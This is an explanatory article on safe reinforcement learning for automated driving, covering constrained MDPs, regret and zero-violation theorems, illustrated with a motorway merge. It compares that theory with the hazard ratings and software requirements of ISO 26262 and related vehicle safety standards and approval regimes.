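# Safe reinforcement learning theory and vehicle safety standards

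## How a car learns to drive by reinforcement learning, and who judges its safety

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using a score for each action to steer it towards actions that score well. Researchers have applied it to automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. Research on safe reinforcement learning also aims to keep the software within a safety limit, and some methods come with proofs that the limit holds throughout training with a probability fixed in advance. Vehicle safety is judged separately, through technical standards, government approvals and recalls. Has any theorem about safe learning become part of how authorities approve a car?

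### A merge as a learning problem

A car on a slip road has to join the motorway before the slip road runs out. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) sets up this manoeuvre as a learning problem in a traffic simulator, with several cooperating cars. The example here needs only one.

The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the situation at each moment. It includes the car's own position and speed, along the road and across it, and the relative positions and speeds of up to four of the nearest vehicles within 150 metres. The software then picks one of five *actions*: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, slow down or hold speed. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number the designers define to express what they want. Teng and colleagues add up a penalty for a collision, a bonus for speed, a term that favours a decent time gap to the vehicle in front, and a penalty that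 grows as the car nears the end of the ramp without having merged. The designers also choose the weight of each term. One complete attempt at the merge is an *episode*.

The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Learning means improving the policy from one episode to the next. In a car, the policy is called the driving policy and is often a neural network. Standards writers use "driving policy" slightly differently. For the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), it means the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions.

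Q-learning is a common way to learn a driving policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses it for motorway driving, including merges. For each state and action, the software estimates the total reward that will follow if the car takes that action and acts well from then on. Suppose the estimate for "move into this gap" is 2. The car moves, collects a reward of 1, and arrives in a situation where the best available action has an estimate of 3. Counting later rewards in full, the new estimate would be 1 + 3 = 4. The software moves the old estimate only part of the way there, so at a learning rate of one tenth it becomes 2.2. After many such corrections the estimates settle, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Motorway traffic has far too many states to list in a table, so Yan and colleagues use neural networks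 to approximate the estimates.

Software that always takes the action it currently rates best never learns what the others would do, so during training it must sometimes try them, which is called exploration. To learn how bad a ten-metre gap is at motorway speed, it must either drive into one or use data from a driver who did. Yan and colleagues regard this trial and error as fundamentally at odds with putting such a vehicle on the road.

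The mathematics also rests on the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the traffic got there. This is the "Markov" in *Markov decision process*, the standard model for reinforcement learning. If the driver behind flashed her headlights three seconds ago to let the car in, and the designers left that out of the state, the model lacks information that a human driver would have used.

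### Adding a safety budget

If a designer leaves safety to the reward, even with a very large penalty for a collision, the car will still take some risk if it gains enough speed and punctuality. How much risk it takes for a given gain is only implicit in the weights.

In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), each step has a safety cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a set limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle that should reach its destination as fast as possible without crossing the middle of the road.

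For the merge, Teng and colleagues charge a cost for a collision and a further cost for coming near one. They measure nearness by time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and the cost is one divided by that time. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it at 5 metres per second is four seconds from impact, so the step costs 0.25 (leaving out the weights). At 10 metres it costs 0.5. A vehicle that is not getting closer costs nothing. With a single car, and with late steps counting as much as early ones, the problem over an episode of n steps is:

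maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ] over all policies π

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and d is the budget. E is the average over all the episodes that policy π could produce, which differ because traffic changes from day to day.

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still have rare, severe close calls. Suppose the budget is 0.5. One policy spends four steps of every merge at ten seconds from a collision, for a total cost of 0.4. In 95 merges out of 100, another policy does not close on any vehicle, but in the other five it spends four steps at half a second from a collision, for a cost of 8 each time. Its average cost is also 0.4, so both policies satisfy the constraint, though few passengers would call them equally safe. Yan and colleagues note more generally that constraints on expectations can still permit violations, especially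 early in training or when conditions change. The model does not specify the cost function, so a designer can choose one that penalizes close calls more steeply.

At the start, the software does not know how other drivers will respond, so it has to discover the best policy by driving. *Regret* is how much less reward it earns while learning than it would have earned by using the best policy that respects the constraint from the outset. In the merge, that could be the time lost by letting usable gaps pass. *Constraint violation* is the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the budget. Liu and colleagues proved a *zero-violation guarantee* for one algorithm, meaning that, with a stated probability, every policy it uses while learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. The algorithm must start from a *safe baseline policy*, one already known to have an expected cost strictly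 below the budget. Waiting for a very large gap might qualify. Current theory, such as *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), starts from the same kind of baseline. Because the zero-violation guarantee concerns expected cost, it would allow the second of the two policies above.

### Learning in a simulator, from stored data and in traffic

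How much a guarantee about learning is worth depends heavily on where the learning happens.

Reinforcement learning needs a massive number of attempts, so physical systems are typically trained in a simulator, according to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025). Because simulated crashes hurt nobody, a proof that the software stayed within its budget during simulated training does not directly protect anyone. Safety depends on the finished policy and on whether it behaves on a real road as it did in the simulator. Imrie and colleagues ask for a simulator that reproduces real-world dynamics and adequately covers the situations the system will meet, which is a demanding requirement. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the software read the exact positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles directly from the simulator, and its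 only sensor detected collisions. A real car has to estimate these positions and speeds from cameras, radar or lidar, and it will sometimes get them wrong.

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains driving software on a log of past journeys by human drivers or earlier software. The new software never chooses a manoeuvre while it learns, so again the learning itself endangers no one. But careful drivers rarely cut into ten-metre gaps, so the log contains little evidence of what happens when someone does, and the software may come to rate highly a manoeuvre that nobody in the log ever tried. A theorem about violations during exploration does not apply here, because there is no exploration.

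When a car learns in traffic, every exploratory action involves other people, so a guarantee that covers each policy used during learning would be useful. Zero-violation theorems address this case, and Liu and colleagues name autonomous vehicles among the systems for which significant violations during learning may be unacceptable.

Developers can also combine the settings. Imrie and colleagues describe training in a simulator, then fine-tuning on the physical system to make up for the difference between the two. However, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning changes a neural network's weights and so makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. If a car kept learning after its approval, it would no longer use the policy that the authority had examined.

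### Who judges the car

A proof about a learning algorithm covers only a small part of what can go wrong on a slip road. The sensors may miss a motorcycle, the brakes may fade, or the designers may have chosen the wrong cost function. Imrie and colleagues find that safe reinforcement learning does not provide systematic assurance across the whole life of a system. Ullrich and colleagues went further in 2024 and wrote that formal proofs of safety could not be expected at that stage for AI systems as complex as those now used for driving.

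A *safety case* is the usual way to pull the scattered evidence together. It is a structured argument, made of claims supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the merging car, the top claim might be that it joins motorways without unreasonable risk. Narrower claims about its sensors, driving policy and brakes would support that claim, each backed by test results or analysis. A theorem could in principle also serve as evidence.

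The "stated use" is the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on new UN rules for automated driving, lists geographic limits, road type, lighting and surrounding traffic among the things a manufacturer would have to describe. If a car's ODD is dry motorways in daylight, the manufacturer needs no evidence about merging in snow, provided the car stays off the motorway when it snows.

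Several kinds of body then have a say, and their powers differ a good deal. Standards organisations publish documents that engineers follow voluntarily, unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Four of these matter most for automated driving:

- ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.
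- ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.
- UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle or other autonomous product.

ISO 26262 covers a radar that fails halfway through a merge, while ISO 21448 covers a driving policy that runs exactly as its programmers intended but still pulls out in front of a lorry. A badly learned policy will usually fall under ISO 21448, and ISO specifically names machine learning as an area where such shortcomings are relevant.

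Under *type approval*, a government authority must by law approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. The European Union and Japan both use this system. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles. Both also take part in a 1958 UN agreement under which members recognise each other's approvals under shared UN regulations. China approves vehicles under its own national system, outside that agreement. In January 2026 its representative told a UN working party about a Chinese regulation based on a draft UN text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

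UN Regulation No. 185 sets common rules under the 1958 agreement for approving vehicles with an ADS. National delegates voted for it in June 2026, together with a parallel global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of roughly one month. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the 1958 agreement's members object. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

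The United States has no type approval for vehicles. Under *self-certification*, a manufacturer certifies on its own authority that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and then sells it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards and their test procedures, but NHTSA (2020) describes the procedures as being for the agency's own compliance checks. A manufacturer can certify a vehicle even if it cannot undergo those tests. Owens, then the agency's deputy administrator, explained in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* that the standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. The rest falls under a general rule that no vehicle may present an unreasonable risk to safety, which NHTSA enforces by investigating defects and requiring recalls. State governments regulate how vehicles operate on their roads.

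No federal standard yet covers how well an ADS must drive. NHTSA began the process of writing one in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By law, the agency must state its requirements in objective terms, with objective tests. For now, a company whose car meets the existing standards can sell it without showing the federal government how its driving policy was trained.

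## What regret bounds and zero-violation theorems prove

Theorems about safe learning usually bound both regret and constraint violation. Researchers measure violation in several ways, and under the most lenient measure, a car can exceed its safety limit in every other episode and still count as having zero violation.

### Regret and the different meanings of violation

Suppose a car attempts the motorway merge K times, with up to H steps per attempt, and uses the policy πₖ in attempt k. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode, and C(π) its expected total cost. The budget is d, and π* is the best policy with C(π*) ≤ d. *Cumulative regret* is then

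Regret(K) = Σ [R(π*) − R(πₖ)]

where Σ adds up all K episodes. Theorists want regret to be *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than K. If it grows like √K, it is about 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Low regret is no evidence of safety. A policy that breaks the budget may well earn more than π*, in which case its regret is negative.

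The most lenient safety measure is *cumulative violation*:

max{0, Σ [C(πₖ) − d]}

Here an episode below the budget offsets an episode above it. Take a budget of 0.5 and three episodes:

| Episode | Expected cost | Cost minus budget | Excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The cumulative violation is zero, although the second policy had nearly twice the permitted cost. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of cancellation unreasonable, since avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. It also happens in practice. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which algorithms oscillated between policies above and below the budget.

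Violation without cancellation, which many papers call *hard* or *positive* violation, counts only the excess:

Σ max{0, C(πₖ) − d}

In the example it is 0.4. A bound on this total is more useful, but many theorems only show that it grows no faster than √K. Unsafe episodes can therefore keep occurring for as long as the car learns, though they must become rarer or milder. Stronger theorems show that the total stays below a constant, however large K becomes.

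A *zero-violation guarantee* is stricter still, and the example fails it at episode 2:

P[C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K] ≥ 1 − δ

The small probability δ applies to the whole run. If δ is 1%, the chance that a run includes any policy over budget is at most 1%, but the theorem does not limit how bad the policies in such a run can be.

*Instantaneous hard constraints* apply to each step instead of the episode's total. Suppose a step may cost at most 0.1, which in the merge means ten seconds from a collision. A car closes on nobody for most of the merge but spends one step 3.3 seconds from a lorry, for a total cost of 0.3. It is inside its episode budget of 0.5 and over its step limit by 0.2. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, add up the excess at every step of every episode, so a cautious moment cannot make up for a dangerous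 one:

Σ Σ max{0, c(s, a) − τ}

Here τ is the limit per step and c(s, a) is the mean cost of action a in state s. Even this strict measure uses an average, so the actual cost at a given step may be higher than c(s, a).

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits on each step can be too conservative. Its example is a drone, which can draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it does not drain its battery. A step limit seems better suited to close calls in traffic, since keeping extra distance from one lorry does not make it safe for a car to pass too close to the next.

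### How an algorithm stays within its budget while it learns

Liu and colleagues' zero-violation algorithm, OptPess-LP, keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and step.

1. The designers supply a safe baseline policy π₀, its expected cost d₀, the budget d and the permitted failure probability δ.
2. For each table entry, the software counts its visits N. It also records the average reward, the average cost and how often each possible next state followed.
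3. It computes a confidence radius β = √(Z/N), which indicates how far an average may be from the true value. Z is the logarithm of 16S²AHK/δ, with S the number of states and A the number of actions.
4. It raises each cost estimate by (1 + HS)β, and each reward estimate by an even larger multiple of β.
5. It recalculates the cost of the baseline with these inflated figures. If the result is at or above the midpoint between d₀ and d, the car drives another baseline episode. Otherwise the software considers every policy whose inflated cost is within the budget, and uses linear programming to find the one with the highest inflated reward.
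6. The car drives one episode with the chosen policy, and the software returns to step 2.

A rarely tried action has a large radius, so its inflated reward makes it more attractive, but its inflated cost makes it harder to fit within the budget. Liu and colleagues call this combination "optimistic pessimism in the face of uncertainty". Exploration is possible only because part of the budget is unused. A policy that mostly follows the baseline and occasionally tries a new action can stay within budget even if that action has a very high cost.

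In the merge, suppose the budget is 0.5 and the baseline, which waits for a very large gap, has a cost of 0.2. A bolder policy has a true cost of 0.4, so it is safe, but the software does not yet have enough data to confirm that. With a margin of 0.3 added for uncertainty, the policy's inflated cost is 0.7 and the software rejects it. Once more data reduce the margin to 0.08, the inflated cost is 0.48 and the car may use the policy. The time lost in between counts as regret.

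The safety proof depends on all the estimates staying within their confidence radii throughout the run, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the true cost of any policy that passes the test in step 5 is no higher than its inflated cost, which is no higher than the budget.

Yu and colleagues explain that inflating the cost of each step by its own uncertainty would not be enough. If the software underestimates how often the driver behind closes the gap, it will underestimate the total cost of a merge even if it overestimates the cost of every step. The HS in step 4 covers errors about what happens next. During the baseline episodes, safety depends on whether the designers were right about d₀, not on the surcharge.

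The caution that the proof relies on can keep OptPess-LP on its baseline policy for a very long time. Consider a toy problem with three states, two actions, 30 steps per episode, 200,000 episodes and a δ of 1%. Z is then about 26, and the multiplier 1 + HS is 91. Even if the baseline led to the same state at each step every time, so that every entry on its path had 200,000 visits, the algorithm would add about 1.04 to the estimated cost of each step, or 31 per episode. But the true cost of a step lies between 0 and 1, so an episode can't cost more than 30. Taken literally, OptPess-LP would run the baseline for all 200,000 episodes. Its theorem would still be true, because there would be no violation and the regret bound is loose enough to allow this.

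### From the first guarantees to 2024

The earliest guarantee in Liu and colleagues' comparison comes from Zheng and Ratliff's *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their algorithm, C-UCRL, satisfies its constraints at every time step with probability 1 − δ, and its regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4)·√(log(T/δ)). It alternates between following a baseline policy for a fixed period and following the best policy that passes a pessimistic cost test for increasingly long periods.

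Zheng and Ratliff assumed that the probability of each next state was known, so C-UCRL had to learn only rewards and costs. That assumption may be reasonable for their example of a Mars rover, but a large part of what a merging car has to learn is how other drivers react. They also left open how to guarantee that at least one policy would pass the cost test in the first episode.

In one simulation, C-UCRL chose repeatedly between two options. Choosing the more rewarding one every time would have violated the constraint, and the best policy within the constraint chose it 75% of the time. C-UCRL started from a baseline that chose each option equally often. The average share of the more rewarding option rose from 50% and never went above 75%.

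Other researchers dealt with unknown transition probabilities in 2020, but at the price of a violation that grew like √K. Liu and colleagues removed the violation in 2021. With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has zero violation and

Regret(K) = Õ( H³√(S³AK)/(d − d₀) + H⁵S³A/min{d − d₀, (d − d₀)²} )

Õ means "at most proportional to", ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, transition probabilities that don't change between episodes, well-behaved noise in the observed rewards and costs, and a known baseline with d₀ < d.

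An algorithm needs the baseline if it has to be safe from the first episode. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret and stay safe in every episode, even in problems with a single state. They consider it realistic to assume a baseline because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Doing nothing is less obviously safe for a car on a slip road that is about to end.

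Liu and colleagues proposed a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for designers who do not know a safe policy but know that some policy achieves a specific cost below the budget. Its regret is still of order √K, and its total violation stays below a constant. However, the theorem's definition of violation lets episodes under budget offset episodes over budget, and the algorithm goes over budget in its early episodes.

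Later work on zero violation focused on reducing the regret bound. In 2022 Bura and colleagues published DOPE, which reduced the factor √(S³) to S. In 2024 Yu and colleagues published DOPE+, which reduced H³ to H^2.5 by using a smaller surcharge. DOPE assumes that a wrong estimate of what happens next could change the remaining cost by as much as H at every step. That cannot happen at every step of the same episode, because the total cost of an episode is at most H. Yu and colleagues proved that the relevant variances add up to at most 2H² over an episode, rather than the H³ obtained by assuming the worst case at each step. They also fixed a minor flaw in DOPE, whose surcharge could grow as data came in even though the proof requires that it never grow.

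Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a problem with three states, averaging five runs of 200,000 episodes with 30 steps each. Neither algorithm violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had the lower regret. But with the constants from the proof, the amount DOPE+ adds to the cost of each step would still be well over 100,000 after 200,000 visits to the same entry, while the real cost of a step is at most 1. The experiment presumably used much smaller constants, to which the theorem does not apply, so it shows that the method can work on a small problem but does not test the guarantee.

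### What the terms of a bound mean

For a large number of episodes, the main part of the DOPE+ bound is

Regret(K) = Õ( H^2.5 · S · √(AK)/(d − d₀) )

- **H** is the number of steps in an episode. Doubling it multiplies the bound by about 5.7.
- **S** is the number of states, and doubling it doubles the bound.
- **A** is the number of actions. Doubling it multiplies the bound by about 1.4.
- **K** is the number of episodes. The bound grows with its square root, so the average regret per episode falls over time.
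- **d − d₀** is the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the baseline. Halving the gap doubles the bound.

The formula shows how fast the bound worsens as the problem grows. Because Õ hides the constants, an engineer cannot use the formula to calculate how many minutes a car will lose or how many episodes it will need.

The gap affects regret partly because the software has to use the baseline until the uncertainty margin fits inside the gap. That margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, so halving the gap makes the wait about four times as long. Yu and colleagues put the number of baseline episodes at Õ(H³S²A/(d − d₀)²), which adds a fixed amount to the regret.

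The gap also matters after the wait, because the best policy may use the entire budget and will then fail the pessimistic test as long as there is any surcharge. Proofs get around this by mixing the best policy with the baseline. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the best policy has a true cost of 0.5 and a surcharge of 0.1. If the baseline's cost is 0.2 (ignoring any surcharge of its own), a mixture with 75% of the best policy has an inflated cost of exactly 0.5. If the baseline's cost is 0.45, the best policy's share can be only a third. The mixture then loses two thirds of the possible improvement in reward instead of a quarter.

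No algorithm can bring the regret down indefinitely. A *lower bound* is a proof that every algorithm must lose at least a certain amount on some problem, and for this setting it is of order

H^1.5 · √(SAK)

The lower bound comes from reinforcement learning without constraints. It also applies to constrained problems, because these include problems whose constraint every policy satisfies. The regret bound for DOPE+ is larger by a factor of H√S/(d − d₀). If the gap d − d₀ grows in proportion to H, the two bounds depend on H in the same way and differ only by a factor of √S. A tight budget makes the difference much larger. In the merge, with 30 steps and a gap of 0.3, H/(d − d₀) is 100.

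### More states than a table can hold

Even a crude description of the merge needs about ten numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives ten billion states. The DOPE+ bound is proportional to the number of states, S, and the linear program that the software solves before each episode also grows with S. The theorems up to 2024 are therefore of little practical use for problems of this size.

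Kitamura and colleagues proved a zero-violation theorem in 2025 that does not depend on the number of states. Instead of a table, their algorithm (OPSE-LCMDP) uses a fixed list of m features, each of which is a number that the software can compute from the state and action. The rewards, the safety values and the transition probabilities must all be exactly linear in these features. With ξ as the safety margin of the baseline, the bound is

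Regret(K) = Õ( H²√(m³K) + m³H⁴/ξ² + H⁴√(m⁵K)/ξ )

The first term is the regret a standard algorithm of this kind would have without any constraint, and the other two are the regret added by the safety constraint.

Linear programming is too slow here, so the software uses a single weight λ that sets how much safety counts relative to reward. If the policy for the largest permitted weight fails the pessimistic test, the car uses the baseline. Otherwise, a binary search finds approximately the smallest weight whose policy passes. Kitamura and colleagues showed that the number of episodes in which the software is still too uncertain about the baseline grows only logarithmically with K, so falling back on the baseline loses little reward.

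In the paper's simulations, the algorithm had zero violation and sublinear regret, while an earlier method for linear problems exceeded its limit. DOPE also had no violations, but it can handle only small numbers of states.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The designers must already know features that make the problem exactly linear, and it is hard to see how anyone would find them for motorway traffic. The theorem also allows only one constraint and requires every episode to start in the same state, whereas real merges start in a different state every time. Adding a fixed first state that draws the starting position at random might cover some of that variation, but Kitamura and colleagues leave starting states chosen by an adversary to future work.

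### What changed in 2026

Several papers this year addressed the dependence on the gap. Zuo and Stradi noted that a baseline may have a much smaller margin than the problem allows. For example, the designers might know only a policy with a cost of 0.45 against a budget of 0.5, although another policy has a cost of 0.1. The known margin is then 0.05, while the largest possible margin, which they call ρ, is at least 0.4.

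Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a better baseline. It makes an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it is examining. Once the pessimistic figure is at least half the optimistic one, it adopts that policy as its new baseline and turns to improving the reward. Considering only the number of episodes and the margins, the result is zero violation with

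Regret(K) = Õ( √K/ρ + 1/((d − d₀)ρ) )

The small initial margin now affects only a fixed loss at the start. With ρ at 0.4, the part that grows with K is one-eighth of what it would be with 1/0.05 in place of 1/ρ. The theorem also allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, extending earlier work by Stradi and colleagues. The transition probabilities and cost distribution must still stay fixed, so "adversarial" in these papers' titles does not mean that other drivers may behave adversarially.

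MA-OPS tries out policies before it knows that they are safe, and it still satisfies the constraint in every episode. It does so with a weighted coin toss. Before each episode the software chooses either the baseline or the new policy at random, then follows its choice to the end. If w is the highest plausible cost of the new policy and exceeds the budget, the probability of trying it is

(d − d₀)/(w − d₀)

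With a budget of 0.5, a baseline cost of 0.2 and a w of 2, this probability is one in six. The expected cost before the toss is 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 2 = 0.5, exactly the budget. The car could therefore follow a policy with four times the permitted expected cost in about one episode out of six, and every episode would still count as safe. The lower cost of the other five episodes doesn't protect the driver in the next lane during that one. If the baseline cost were 0.45, the car could try the new policy in only about one episode out of 31, which again shows why a small margin slows learning.

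Zuo and Stradi also proved a matching lower bound. Any algorithm that is safe in every episode must have regret of at least order √K/ρ + 1/((d − d₀)ρ) on some problem. The proof needs only a single step and three actions. The √K part comes from comparing two nearly identical problems, one where a rewarding action's cost exactly meets the budget and one where it slightly exceeds it. A safe algorithm cannot distinguish the two for a long time, so it has to limit its use of that action in both. This settles the best achievable order of regret when rewards may change arbitrarily. For rewards with a fixed distribution, Kitamura and colleagues reported in 2025 that a constant regret term proportional to 1/ξ² is unavoidable, but that it was unknown whether the 1/ξ factor multiplying √K is also unavoidable.

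Other 2026 results relax the safety requirement in return for weaker assumptions. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software starts without a known safe policy and spends a limited number of episodes looking for one. It may break the constraint during the search, but with high probability every later policy is safe. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves that total violation stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, even when safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. However, its regret bound grows like K^(5/6), where K is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

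The algorithm in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps every exploratory policy within its constraints. It changes the policy's parameters in small steps, so that each update uses at most half of a conservative estimate of the remaining margin. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − Tδ over T updates, so 99% confidence over 10,000 updates requires a δ of one in a million.

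The guarantees are much weaker when states are continuous and the software has to learn the features. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) proves only that regret and violation both grow no faster than K^(3/4), and leaves the best possible rate open. The algorithm uses 2H + 1 trajectories per round, or 61 for an episode of 30 steps. Some of these are auxiliary trajectories for learning the features, and neither total counts their rewards or safety values. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a road the auxiliary trajectories would be real journeys, and the bound would not cover safety violations during them.

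Zuo and colleagues studied constraints on individual steps. They define an action as safe only if its own mean cost is within the limit and every state that could follow also offers a safe action. Pulling alongside a lorry may meet the cost limit but still be unsafe if the slip road is about to end and the car could have nowhere to go. The researchers found that such constraints can even make learning easier, because ruling out unsafe actions may also remove some of the randomness in the rewards.

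Their algorithm requires a safe policy to exist from the starting state, but the designers don't need to know one. It permits violations during learning, totaling up to Õ(H√(SAK) + S²AH²). Earlier algorithms satisfied instantaneous constraints throughout learning with high probability, but they had to be given safe actions or policies at the start. The one Shi and colleagues published in 2023 also required information about which states could follow each action.

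## What ISO 26262, SOTIF, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask for

A zero-violation theorem takes the cost function and the budget as given. Most of the work in the vehicle safety standards comes before these are chosen. Engineers list what could go wrong, decide how much risk is tolerable, and keep records so that others can check their reasoning.

### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, exposure and controllability, and the ratings determine an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL) (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). ASIL D requires the most rigorous development and ASIL A the least. Events that fall below ASIL A are classed as QM, for "quality management", meaning a company's ordinary quality control is enough.

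Suppose a fault in the merging car's radar makes it report an empty lane while a lorry is there, and the car pulls out.

The highest severity class, S3, covers life-threatening or fatal injuries, so a collision with a lorry at motorway speed belongs there. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault could do harm. The top class, E4, covers situations that occur on almost every drive, as merging does for someone who commutes by motorway. Controllability describes whether the people involved could still prevent the accident, and engineers choose the worst class, C3, if fewer than 90% of drivers could. Nobody is driving this car and the lorry driver may have only a second to react, so the rating is C3.

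The standard lists every combination in a table, but for classes of 1 and above, adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower is QM. The radar fault scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is ASIL D. With a supervising driver who could steer back in time in at least 90% of cases, controllability would improve to C2 and the rating would fall to ASIL C.

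The exposure rating is debatable. A merge takes perhaps ten seconds of a half-hour drive, or about 0.6% of the time, and a situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time is only E2. That would make the total eight and the rating ASIL B. Engineers can also rate exposure by frequency, which seems the better choice here because the radar could fail unnoticed early in the trip and cause the crash at the next slip road.

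The engineers then write a *safety goal*, for instance that the car must not move into an occupied lane. The goal takes on the ASIL of the hazard, and so does every requirement derived from it, down to individual hardware and software components. For software, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) covers the specification of safety requirements, the architecture, the design and verification of each unit, integration, and tests of the finished software. Part 8 adds supporting records, which in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft of the next edition, include configuration management, change management, documentation and confidence in software tools.

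A higher ASIL calls for more methods. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended way to handle software errors is *graceful degradation*, which means dropping less important functions to keep the essential ones safe. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. For the merge, this could be a second, separately written program that checks whether the lane is empty.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the principle behind ISO 26262's software requirements: if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptably low. The standard does not require them to measure the software's error rate. A zero-violation theorem does almost the opposite, limiting the expected cost of the policies themselves without any requirement on how the code is written. But the theorem applies to the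 algorithm on paper, so if a programmer drops a term from the confidence radius, the proof doesn't cover the resulting program. The reviews and tests in Part 6 are a reasonable way to catch such mistakes.

The draft of ISO 26262 excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. Its requirements will therefore not catch a policy that runs correctly but misjudges a gap in traffic.

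### How well the software requirements fit machine learning

Salay and Czarnecki checked each requirement in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 Part 6 to see which would still work for machine learning. They counted 83 software methods: 8 coding guidelines, 27 for software architecture, 22 for the design and verification of units, 23 for unit and integration testing, and 3 for checking the safety requirements on the complete system.

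Salay and Czarnecki found two main obstacles. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers cannot check a pedestrian detector against one. They also cannot look for mistakes in a neural network by reading it, as they can with code. To measure the effect of these obstacles, Salay and Czarnecki gave each method that ISO 26262 recommends one point and each method it highly recommends two. They then calculated the share of points developers could still earn, averaged over the four ASILs.

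| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| Complete specification, but engineers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking a design or its code against the specification, for example by formal proof. About three quarters of the verification methods do not apply to a neural network, even if its specification is perfect. Testing is barely affected, since a tester needs to know only the right output. Salay and Czarnecki did not score the case of a neural network with an imperfect specification, which is probably the usual case for a learned driving policy.

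The specification problem may be smaller for a driving policy than for a pedestrian detector, because designers of a constrained Markov decision process have already defined a cost function and a budget mathematically. Where a complete specification is impossible, Salay and Czarnecki recommend a *partial specification*, which they define as a formal constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy. An example would be "Never accelerate when the time to collision is under four seconds." A budget for the expected cost of an episode would not meet this definition, because it puts no limit on any single decision. It is closer to what they call a probabilistic constraint, which can show that a large set of decisions looks wrong but cannot identify a wrong one.

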